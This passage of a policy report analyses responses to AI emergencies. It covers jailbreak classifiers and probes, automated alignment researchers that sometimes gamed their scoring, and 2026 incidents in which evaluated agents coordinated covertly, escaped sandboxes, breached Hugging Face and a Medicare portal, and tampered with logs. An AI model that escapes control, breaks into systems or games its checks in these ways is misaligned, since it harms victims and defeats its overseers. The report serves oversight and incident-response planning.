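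Anthropic restored access with a new classifier within three weeks. Training the classifier may have taken much less time, since the company also had to wait for the government to lift its controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports Anthropic's claim that when the classifier misses the reported jailbreak, the answers aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

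The classifier's success rate of more than 99% applies to the method Amazon reported. If Peng and colleagues' results are a guide, it probably does less well against altered versions of that method. Anthropic has since published a list of the harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and aren't meant to prevent, and an early draft of a scale for rating how severe jailbreaks are. An agreed scale could help developers and governments decide which jailbreaks justify withdrawing a model and which can wait for the next update.

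### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks on its Gemini models. These requests are hard to filter because a defender checking software for flaws asks many of the same questions as an attacker. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared probes with a more compute-intensive method, in which a full language model judges each request. The table gives results for a simple probe, the improved probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

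| Test | Simple probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that an AI model had disguised missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

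The simple probe looked adequate on short attacks but missed almost every attack in very long prompts. Kramár and colleagues had trained both probes only on short prompts, because including long ones made training 22 times as expensive. They closed most of the gap by changing how the probe combines readings from different parts of a prompt. An emergency team that tested its new classifier only on short prompts would miss this problem.

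The improved probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. In the cheapest accurate arrangement, the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of requests, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This produced slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed probes based on this research.

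The last row of the table is the least encouraging. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Developers also have to train a new probe for each new model, as they do with sparse autoencoders. A separate classifier is easier to move between models because it takes ordinary text as input, and Peng and colleagues used the same one to guard three different models.

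### Adding examples without retraining

A developer could even skip retraining by keeping known attacks in a database. *Retrieval-Augmented Defense* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks up stored attacks resembling a new request and uses them to infer what the user really wants and which kind of jailbreak the request contains. To cover a newly discovered attack, the operator adds it to the database. The operator can also adjust the balance between missed attacks and wrongful refusals. In tests, the system made strong jailbreaks much less effective while refusing few harmless requests.

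This could cut the technical part of the adaptation to minutes. But Peng and colleagues' method, which showed the checking model similar examples, worked in much the same way and protected less well than retraining. A sensible plan might use the database on the first day and a retrained classifier once it is ready.

### Automated researchers

A filter blocks bad requests and answers but leaves the model unchanged. Some failures, such as a tendency to deceive or flatter users, call for retraining the model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to do this retraining on their own. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, made-up claims and privacy violations.

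For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After another AI model approved the code, they trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings before trying again.

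The score came from three to five public tests of the failure. For each test, the program calculated

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

so a model that improved from 60% to 80% had closed half the gap. The program then took the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any one of them is zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving on one test and neglecting the others. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

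The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top-scoring methods also improved results on a test the agents never saw, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In longer simulated conversations, the retrained models behaved better in almost every case.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and on average the agents passed it after 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction.

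Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which probably benefited from luck. Specialists at the leading companies might also have done better. Still, the agents were much cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a person.

In another test, closer to a real product, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The score covered only the ten failures, so it doesn't show that the model was nearly as well behaved overall as the released version.

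The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the flagged attempts became a reported method, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

The most important limitation in an emergency is that the agents need tests to optimise against. When the researchers gave them only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others. After an unforeseen failure, a developer might have no test at all. AISI took two months to publish results from a new test after its July incident, far longer than the agents took to find a remedy. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few records of a new failure into a realistic test, which could remove much of this delay. They also warn that some failures may appear only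 after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment on them would take much longer than 30 minutes.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a further danger in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. When research is hard to check, automated researchers could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a developer might then release a dangerous model believing it to be safe. Chen and colleagues chose failures with established tests partly to avoid this problem. In an emergency, a developer would be under pressure to trust a fix before anyone had shown that its tests measured the right thing.

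### Where retraining fails

All these methods begin after somebody has noticed the threat. A written rule can cover a danger before the first attack, but only if its writers have thought of that danger. If the developer in the hospital example had not found the three conversations, it would have had nothing to train on.

Attackers also respond to each new defence. A virus mutates at random, but a criminal can deliberately try hundreds of variations on a jailbreak until one works. A developer therefore has to keep watching for new attacks and retraining its classifiers, and each new classifier may refuse additional harmless requests.

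Accidents are easier in this respect, because nobody alters the invoices to avoid detection. The developer could train a classifier on the 200 invoices that the payment agents misread, and hold similar invoices for a person to check. A false alarm would only delay a payment by a few hours, so the developer could set a low threshold for holding invoices. Nobody appears to have tested rapid retraining on this kind of failure, although the method may work best there.

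Finally, a safeguard protects only the models whose operators apply it. The hospital attackers could run an open-weight model without any classifier, and an agent that had copied itself to rented machines would no longer be subject to its developer's filters. An overhead of about 1% is too small to be an excuse for not using such safeguards, but a company still has to learn of the threat. Developers could share rules and examples, which any of them could use to train a classifier for its own models.

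## How response capacity performed in the 2026 agent incidents

In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of companies and public bodies while their developers were training or testing them. These incidents are the closest thing so far to a live test of general readiness, because the victims had no part in the tests and responders mostly had to use tools they already had. The attack on Hugging Face in July is the best documented.

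### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit flaws in software to retrieve a hidden answer. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products and weren't supposed to reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that should have been working separately left messages for one another on an internal server. They then got online and searched other companies' systems for answers. The model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

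The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday, July 11. They ran code on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13. On July 16, Hugging Face published a notice about an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The company had told law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

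Hugging Face could protect its own systems, but it couldn't stop the agents at their source. From July 13 to 19, agents attacked OpenAI's internal network and gained full control of a research cluster. On July 19, a security alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, told the company, and disclosed its involvement publicly on July 21. Hugging Face's notice presumably helped OpenAI make the connection.

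OpenAI then quarantined the prototype's weights and brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, it strengthened its research systems and moved staff to security and safety work. On August 26, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and some other research was slowly resuming under new controls.

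A pause in training applies as broadly as a rollback, but OpenAI reported that its pause had a significant cost and delayed research. The company decided for itself when to stop and what would count as safe enough to restart.

### Six weeks of warnings

The alert on July 19 came after several others. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's technical report gives the details.

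In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the server to exchange messages, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. The server failed on July 4 under the load from the agents. The next day, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it.

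OpenAI took the server offline the same day as that discovery, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On July 6 it told the software's maker about the flaw, and on July 7 it restarted the tests. By July 8, agents were online again through a different route.

Finding and closing the hole would have been a reasonable response to most intruders, but these agents were still trying to solve the same tasks and could look for another. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of the July 5 response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. So the company had detected the problem three times and contained it once before the attack on Hugging Face, but had not diagnosed it.

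### Anthropic's evaluations and Australian Medicare

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs. It found three cases in which Claude models had broken into organisations' production systems, according to The Space Lab's *Trump's White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026). The earliest was in April. Anthropic announced the breaches on July 30, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its own.

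Part of the cause was a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner that left the test machines connected to the live internet, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga. The models' instructions described an offline simulation.

In the third case, OpenAI agents gained unauthorised access on June 18 to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the access.

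The table counts from the first access in each case. For Hugging Face, that means the entry into its production systems on July 11.

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's evaluations | Australian Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who detected it | Hugging Face; separately, OpenAI's security monitoring | Anthropic, by searching old records | OpenAI |
| Time to detection | About 2 days for Hugging Face; 8 days for OpenAI | About 3 to 4 months for the earliest case | 44 to 74 days |
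| Time to disclosure | 5 days by Hugging Face; 10 days by OpenAI | 91 to 120 days for the earliest case | 84 days until OpenAI told the government |
| What contained it | Hugging Face cut off access; OpenAI later stopped the runs | Probably nothing at the time | Unclear |
| Tools that already existed | Logs, security alerts, the power to stop runs, and monitors that OpenAI hadn't applied to these tests | Records of the runs | OpenAI's logs and security monitoring |

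The figures for Anthropic and Medicare are ranges because the dates are known only to the month. Even at the low end, both developers took weeks or months to notice what their own agents had done. AISI took three days in its July incident.

The Medicare access happened 23 days before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed the access within a day or two, it would have had about three weeks to reconsider its tests. Late notice also gives victims less time to save evidence. Organisations typically keep security logs for about 90 days, according to TechRadar, so one that learned of a breach 84 days afterwards would have about six days left to save the evidence. One of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip that went unnoticed for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

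### Logs, monitors and the power to stop

Logs were the most useful tool in these incidents. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic could not have found the breaches without its records. If each breach occurred in a single run, a random sample of 1,000 of the 141,000 transcripts would have had only about a 2% chance of including one.

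Most of the diagnosis also came from logs. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved. It concluded that agents facing apparently impossible tasks had kept trying riskier methods. Many already had the answer but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it, so they attacked Hugging Face without improving their scores.

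OpenAI published this explanation on August 26, 37 days after linking its agents to the attack. It is now training models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble this one.

Investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning for their diagnosis. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" before continuing. Investigators can't count on finding such explicit statements from newer models like GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

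OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That claim is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the attack, so the ones it had in early July might have done worse. An alert also wouldn't have been enough by itself, since responders received one on June 27 and let the run continue.

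The lack of monitoring is hard to excuse on scientific grounds. Monitoring doesn't interfere with the model's work the way a filter that blocks hacking does, so OpenAI could have used it without spoiling the measurement.

OpenAI could have stopped the runs at any point, but no firm rule required its staff to do so. Under a new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Like a rollback, a pause doesn't require a diagnosis. Thirty minutes would have been fast enough for an attack that lasted a weekend, but some of the agents' decisions took less time. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to proceed. OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually trigger shutdowns automatically.

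### Outside investigators

OpenAI also let outsiders examine what its agents had done. Two employees of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

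Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board. Within four hours they developed a way to cheat on the whole test, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. They even tried to tamper with logs, and an investigation based on logs is reliable only if the logs are protected.

The count covers July 7 to 13, which OpenAI had defined as the incident. It leaves out the May sightings, the June alert and the decision to restart the tests on July 7. An outside account of those decisions would be at least as useful as an account of the agents' behaviour, because another company is more likely to repeat a poor decision about an alert than to face the same attack.

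According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They could learn more by retraining a model without parts of that data and seeing whether it behaves differently. Developers could agree to most of this in advance, much as they already agree to let governments test their models, and investigators could then start within days.

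### A narrow set of cases

All three incidents were relatively easy to contain. The agents ran on closed models, in runs that the developer or its partners controlled, and nobody outside was directing them. Responders never had to recall an open-weight model, and the publicly known cases don't show whether responders could find an agent that had copied itself to rented machines. Chip controls and model rollback were of little use because the developers could end the runs.

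The public record also comes largely from companies whose own conduct was in question. OpenAI wrote the main account of its own missed warnings, and Anthropic selected and described the breaches it found. Hugging Face's notice is valuable partly because it came from a victim and appeared before OpenAI gave its version.

There were more incidents than these three. TechRadar reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The article's writer, whose company sells security services, thinks the true total is probably over 80. Average detection times based on known cases are probably too short, because they leave out incidents that nobody has detected.

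### Ten practices for the next incident

The US government had only begun to plan for such events when they happened. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for adding AI to existing incident-response methods. NIST held its first workshop on the subject on May 14, 2026, two days after an OpenAI agent left the first note on the message board. Raunak and Cihon's slides for the workshop had "Sketching the Problem Space" in their title.

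On October 16, NIST published ten voluntary practices for AI incidents with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The practices build on NIST's existing guidance for cyber incidents and on its centre's experience of testing frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA and CISA AI incident practices*. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The table is based on the National Law Review's summary.

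| Phase | Practices | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1 and 2 | Give agents only the access they need, build ways to stop them quickly, and hold drills |
| Detect | 3 and 4 | Monitor agents' reasoning, software and network traffic, and keep the monitors out of their reach |
| Respond | 5 and 6 | Preserve evidence, shut down the affected agents automatically, and pause similar ones |
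| Recover | 7 | Check that containment works before restarting |
| Report | 8, 9 and 10 | Tell affected organisations, the government and, where appropriate, the public |

The practices define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures for limiting the agents' task or keeping them under human oversight. (SI stands for super intelligence, the US government's term for AI.) An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

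The agent that copied itself to rented machines would clearly meet this definition. The hospital attack would not, because criminals directed the model. The payment agents are harder to classify. The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions as an example, but agents that misread an invoice may be trying to follow instructions and may not have bypassed any control. The general methods could still help in all three cases, although the document focuses on only one kind of emergency.

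Organisations should keep the evidence an investigation needs, including the model's weights, earlier saved versions and the environment in which it ran. They should also keep records of actions the system blocked, which may show what an agent was trying to do. Logs should be timestamped and tamper-resistant. People should verify the key facts, and a model from a different family should cross-check them, since a closely related model might share the faults of the one under investigation.

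Before restarting, an organisation should rebuild from verified versions of the model and software, and fix or report the flaws that the agents used. It should confirm that monitors, network limits and shutdown controls work, and show that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agents did. It should record the remaining risk and why it decided to restart.

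If a developer trains a model simply by penalising the bad behaviour that its monitor catches, the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up. The practices therefore call for recovery methods that neither reinforce the original behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

### Which practices would have changed the outcome

The shutdown practice would probably have made the most difference to Hugging Face. If OpenAI had stopped the affected agents on June 27 and paused similar ones, it would have had two weeks to investigate before the date of the attack. But if staff had then fixed one flaw and restarted the agents, as they did in July, the shutdown might only have delayed the attack.

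The conditions for restarting would have helped with that second mistake, although the replay test would have been a weak part of them. OpenAI had blocked the routes it knew about by July 7, so the new controls could well have passed a replay of the earlier intrusion. The agents then used a flaw that nobody had known about. Working monitors and a reliable way to stop agents may also help against new threats, which a replay of a past intrusion does not test for.

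OpenAI also restarted with a model that had trained while agents were using the message board. OpenAI had repaired the server but hadn't checked what the model might have learned during that training. The requirement to verify weights as well as software should have prompted this check, though OpenAI might have struggled to complete it in a few days.

In Anthropic's case, a strict list of permitted internet addresses could have stopped the agents, whatever their instructions described. The company and its partner would have had to test the restriction before starting, because they mistakenly believed the machines were already offline. This is the clearest example of an easy, general measure that should have worked.

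The notification practice would have removed only part of the 84-day delay in telling the Australian government. OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to learn of the access and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government, so even same-day notice would have come at least 44 days after the access. Better monitoring could have shortened the time OpenAI took to find out, which was the longer part of the delay.

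All of this assumes that companies follow the practices, which are voluntary. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that senior leaders at the organisation decide whether the risk is low enough to start or resume. Those leaders may be under pressure to release a model. The National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, which could give them some force in contracts and lawsuits. Separate legal reporting duties still apply.

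### Organisations on the receiving end

Most of the ten practices don't apply to Hugging Face or Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, because neither was training or evaluating the agents that broke into its systems. TechRadar criticises this gap and notes that a developer can revoke only the credentials it controls. Victims have to cancel the rest themselves and search for whatever the agents left behind. The article recommends that organisations keep their own logs where agents can't change them and make sure developers know whom to contact.

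These measures are general too. The hospitals in the earlier example could use them even though their attackers ran an open-weight model that no developer was monitoring. A hospital that could detect an intrusion and isolate its records within minutes would be safer whether the attacker was a criminal, a criminal's agent or an agent that had escaped from a test.

Participants in NIST's workshop identified further problems for these defenders. Isolating one infected computer may not stop an agent that can also act through other tools and online services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, because an AI system can respond differently to the same situation. The participants recommended limiting each agent's permissions and being able to withdraw them quickly.

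NIST plans to update its main incident-response guide, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a second on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency may also organise exercises in which participants work through an imagined incident. The second part could cover the payment agents, which fit the October definition poorly. The British government is working with the NCSC and AISI on how to respond to incidents involving agents, according to Tech.eu's report on the AI minister's October speech.

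## A calculation comparing shared capacity with separate preparation

A government with a limited budget has to divide it between general readiness and preparation for specific threats. A simple calculation can show which assumptions matter most to a sensible division. All its numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured most of the quantities it uses for AI, so the results can't set a budget.

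### Ten threats

The average yearly loss from a threat is

yearly loss = probability per year × damage per week × weeks until countered

Suppose there are ten possible AI emergencies. Each has a 2% chance of happening in any year and would do $1 billion of damage a week until responders countered it. Without preparation, that would take them 20 weeks. Each threat therefore costs an average of 0.02 × $1 billion × 20 = $0.4 billion a year, and all ten cost $4 billion.

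The government could spend $0.5 billion a year to maintain shared capacity, such as a reporting office, a team of evaluators, and engineers who can retrain classifiers. This would cut the response time for any of the ten threats to 8 weeks. Alternatively, it could spend $0.2 billion a year per threat on specific preparation, which would cut the response time to 2 weeks but is possible only for foreseen threats.

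| Strategy | Yearly spending | Average yearly damage | Total | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | $0 | $4.0bn | $4.0bn | – |
| Shared capacity | $0.5bn | $1.6bn | $2.1bn | $1.9bn |
| Specific preparation for five threats | $1.0bn | $2.2bn | $3.2bn | $0.8bn |
| Specific preparation for all ten | $2.0bn | $0.4bn | $2.4bn | $1.6bn |
| Shared capacity, plus specific preparation for five | $1.5bn | $1.0bn | $2.5bn | $1.5bn |

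Shared capacity saves $2.4 billion by preventing damage, or $1.9 billion after subtracting its cost. Specific preparation saves $0.16 billion per threat after its cost, or $0.8 billion if the government has foreseen five of the ten threats. Shared capacity saves more even if the government has foreseen all ten, because the government pays for it only once. Shared capacity needs at least three threats to cover its cost, and at least seven to save more than specific preparation for every threat.

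The last row of the table may be surprising, since adding specific preparation to shared capacity makes the total worse. On its own, specific preparation shortens a response by 18 weeks. Once shared capacity exists, it shortens the response by only 6 weeks, from 8 to 2, and its price hasn't changed. It then pays only if

probability × $1 billion × 6 > $0.2 billion

which means a probability above about 3.3% a year. Without shared capacity, anything above 1.1% would have been enough.

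A less likely threat can still justify specific preparation if it does more damage, because the calculation multiplies probability by weekly damage. A threat with a 1% yearly chance qualifies if it would cost more than about $3.3 billion a week. Frequent small incidents can also qualify. If agents under test broke into outside organisations 15 times a year, specific preparation would be worthwhile once each break-in did about $2.2 million of damage a week, assuming the same response times.

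### Damage that comes quickly

In the calculation so far, damage continues at a steady rate until someone stops it. Many AI emergencies would probably be over much sooner. Suppose instead that a threat does all its damage within four weeks. Responders with shared capacity finish in week 8, too late to prevent any of the damage, so the government has wasted its $0.5 billion.

Specific preparation still prevents the damage of weeks 3 and 4. For a threat with a 2% yearly chance, this justifies spending $0.2 billion a year only if the damage exceeds $5 billion a week. At the original $1 billion a week, neither strategy is worth its cost, and the government would do better to spend the money on prevention instead of response.

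This result depends on treating shared capacity as a single tool that takes 8 weeks, but some general measures are much quicker than others. The GPT-4o rollback took OpenAI about two days, while a new test took AISI two months. If shared capacity could stop any of the ten threats within one week, it would prevent three of the four weeks of damage and save $0.1 billion a year net of its cost. It would break even with a response time of a week and a half.

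An emergency that lasts a weekend, as the attack on Hugging Face did, is too fast even for a two-week response. Only measures already running, such as automatic shutdown or strict limits on what an agent can reach, could reduce the damage.

### When the shared tool fails

The calculation has also assumed that shared capacity always works. Let q be the chance that it fails, leaving responders to take the full 20 weeks. With the original steady damage, its net saving in billions of dollars is

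2.4 × (1 − q) − 0.5

This stays positive while q is below about 79%, so a tool that failed three times out of four would still be worth having. But if q is above 46%, the government would save more by preparing specifically for the five threats it has foreseen, if those preparations are reliable.

These averages don't show whether failures tend to occur together. Ten threats at 2% a year produce about two emergencies per decade. Suppose that q is 20% and two emergencies occur in a decade. If failures are independent, the chance that the tool fails both times is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If failure comes from one hidden flaw that affects every emergency, the chance is 20%. The average loss is the same, but the country is five times as likely to be left without a working response twice in the second case. Such a flaw could arise if every developer used the same language model to generate training examples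 for its classifiers. A type of attack missing from those examples could get past all of the classifiers.

*Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, by Glennerster, Che and colleagues, considers the six COVID-19 vaccines that were in phase 3 trials by August 2020. In its model, each of the four most promising has a 29% chance of success. If those chances were independent, the chance that at least one of the four succeeds would be about 75%. But three of them used the same platform, inactivated virus, and could all fail for the same reason, which reduces the figure to 63%. Replacing one of the three with an mRNA vaccine raises it to 66%, even though the mRNA vaccine had only a 22% chance by itself.

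Suppose a second shared tool for AI also costs $0.5 billion a year, has the same failure rate, q, as the first, and fails for unrelated reasons. The second tool helps only when it works and the first fails, so it adds $2.4 billion × q × (1 − q) to the average saving. That covers its cost only if q is between about 30% and 70%. At lower failure rates the first tool rarely needs a backup, and at higher rates the backup is too unreliable. A second tool with the same hidden flaw as the first would add nothing at any failure rate.

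Specific preparation can serve as a backup too. If the shared tool may fail, the break-even probability for adding specific preparation falls from 3.3% to

0.2 ÷ (6 + 12q)

When q is one in three, this comes to exactly 2%. A government that expects its shared capacity to fail more than one time in three should also prepare for each of the five threats it has foreseen. Since nobody has tested most of the AI candidates in a real emergency, a failure rate of one in three doesn't seem too pessimistic.

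### Harm that nobody can reverse

The model measures all harm in dollars and averages it over many years. This is reasonable for losses that a country can make up later, but it works badly for an irreversible disaster, such as permanently losing control of a powerful AI system, because no normal years would follow to offset the loss.

Even a small chance of such a disaster changes the results greatly. Suppose each week of an emergency carries a 1% chance of an irreversible loss that the government values at $1 trillion. That adds $10 billion a week to the average damage, and the probability above which specific preparation is worth adding to shared capacity falls from 3.3% to 0.3%. The result now depends almost entirely on the 1% and the $1 trillion, which are both guesses, so the calculation is much less useful for loss of control than for misread invoices.

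### Opponents who adapt

Each threat in the model keeps its 2% probability whatever the government does. That may be roughly true of accidents, but criminals can choose where to attack. If the government prepared for five kinds of attack and all the attackers switched to the other five, each of those would have a 4% yearly chance. The average yearly damage would be 5 × 0.04 × $1 billion × 20 = $4 billion, the same as with no preparation, even though the government would be spending $1 billion a year.

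Attackers probably wouldn't all switch, since some lack the skills for another method. Any switching reduces the value of specific preparation, while shared capacity covers the attacks they switch to. However, attackers can study a shared defence, and one way round it might work for all ten kinds of attack. In Peng and colleagues' tests, a retrained classifier let through about 16 times as many altered attacks as familiar ones. A fixed q is therefore too optimistic for any shared tool that attackers can probe repeatedly, unless its operators keep updating it.

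### Probabilities nobody knows

The 2% figure is invented, but the best choice doesn't depend on its exact value. In the original version, with five of the ten threats foreseen, shared capacity alone is the cheapest strategy for any probability between about 0.4% and 3.3%. Below that range, doing nothing is cheapest, and above it, the cheapest strategy is to have shared capacity and also prepare for the five foreseen threats. The choice would therefore stay the same if the true probability were nearly five times lower than 2%, but not if it were twice as high.

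The number of threats is even harder to defend, because assuming that five of ten are unforeseen requires counting dangers that nobody has thought of. General capacity would be worth much less than the table indicates if there were only one unforeseen threat, and much more if there were 50.

### What economists have estimated for vaccines

The data on pandemics are much better. In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) estimated how severe epidemics tend to be from records since 1600, and how often they now occur from the past 20 years. They then added up the expected losses from deaths, reduced economic output and missed schooling for epidemics of each size, and found an average loss of $712 billion a year worldwide.

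The calculation covers a programme that would spend $60 billion initially and $5 billion a year afterwards on factories and supplies for vaccines. Together with what governments could build during a pandemic, this would provide enough capacity to vaccinate 70% of the world's population within six months, about seven months sooner than if governments started building only once the pandemic began. In present value, the programme would prevent $539 billion of additional losses in the next major pandemic at an extra cost of $35 billion, for a net gain of $504 billion.

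The vaccine programme's benefits are about 15 times its extra cost, compared with about five times for shared capacity in the AI example. The vaccine result is also harder to overturn, because pandemics would have to be 20 times less likely before the programme stopped being worthwhile.

The estimate also allows for the possibility that both kinds of vaccine fail against the same virus. The programme divides its capacity between mRNA and older kinds of vaccine, and Glennerster, Snyder and Tan assume a 50% chance that both work against the next virus, a 15% chance that only mRNA does, and a 15% chance that only the older kinds do. Relying on mRNA alone would therefore fail 35% of the time. Having both reduces the chance of failure to 20%, though it would be about 12% if the two kinds failed independently.

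Reserve capacity may also fail when a government needs it. During COVID-19, the US company Emergent BioSolutions failed to meet its reserve contracts for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine because of contamination. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan recommend letting manufacturers use the reserved factories for other vaccines between pandemics, which would help show that they still work and recover part of their cost. AI evaluators and incident responders could similarly stay in practice by doing routine testing and handling smaller incidents.

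The probability of a severe pandemic is uncertain even with four centuries of records. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan expect one at least as bad as COVID-19 about once in 105 years, while Glennerster, Che and colleagues cite another estimate of at least once in 50 years. Expected losses depend even more on the very worst cases. The main estimate excludes any pandemic deadlier than the highest credible estimate for the 1918 flu. Removing that limit more than doubles expected losses, to about $1.5 trillion a year, and most of the increase comes from disasters worse than any in the records. An estimate for AI would also depend on extreme cases, but there are no comparable records to base it on.

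These figures are good evidence for building capacity early, but they don't show that shared capacity is better than specific preparation. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan compared building early with building late, but didn't compare either with designing vaccines in advance for particular viruses. They also estimated the value of factories, but not of the research behind a vaccine platform. Glennerster, Che and colleagues say a similar estimate for research is still under way. For AI, the closest equivalent to the factories may be the capacity to install a finished fix on every affected computer. None of the six candidates provides this for computers outside a developer's control.

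A separate study suggests how much specific preparation can add once a fast general response exists. It modelled a stockpiled vaccine that protects against many relatives of the COVID-19 virus, in a pandemic where a vaccine tailored to the new virus was ready in about three months. According to CEPI's *New study shows all-in-one coronavirus vaccines could save millions of lives*, the stockpile could still cut deaths by 43% if each infected person initially passed the virus to 3.5 others. That percentage doesn't include the cost of the stockpile, so it doesn't show whether the stockpile is worth buying. But coronaviruses have caused three serious outbreaks since 2002, and in the AI calculation a threat that frequent and damaging would easily justify its own preparation.

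### Who would pay

A company deciding whether to build shared capacity would count only the losses it expected to bear itself. If a developer bore a fifth of the damage in the AI example, shared capacity would save it $0.48 billion a year, slightly less than the $0.5 billion cost. It would therefore decline to build the capacity, even though the net benefit to society would be $1.9 billion a year.

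Vaccine makers face a much larger gap between price and social value. Glennerster, Che and colleagues report that COVID-19 vaccines sold for less than $60 per course in 2022, when the estimated value to society was $6,200. They therefore favour public funding, and contracts that pay manufacturers to expand capacity as well as to deliver doses. Added capacity also helps buyers further back in the queue, whereas a contract for doses alone may only move one buyer ahead of others.

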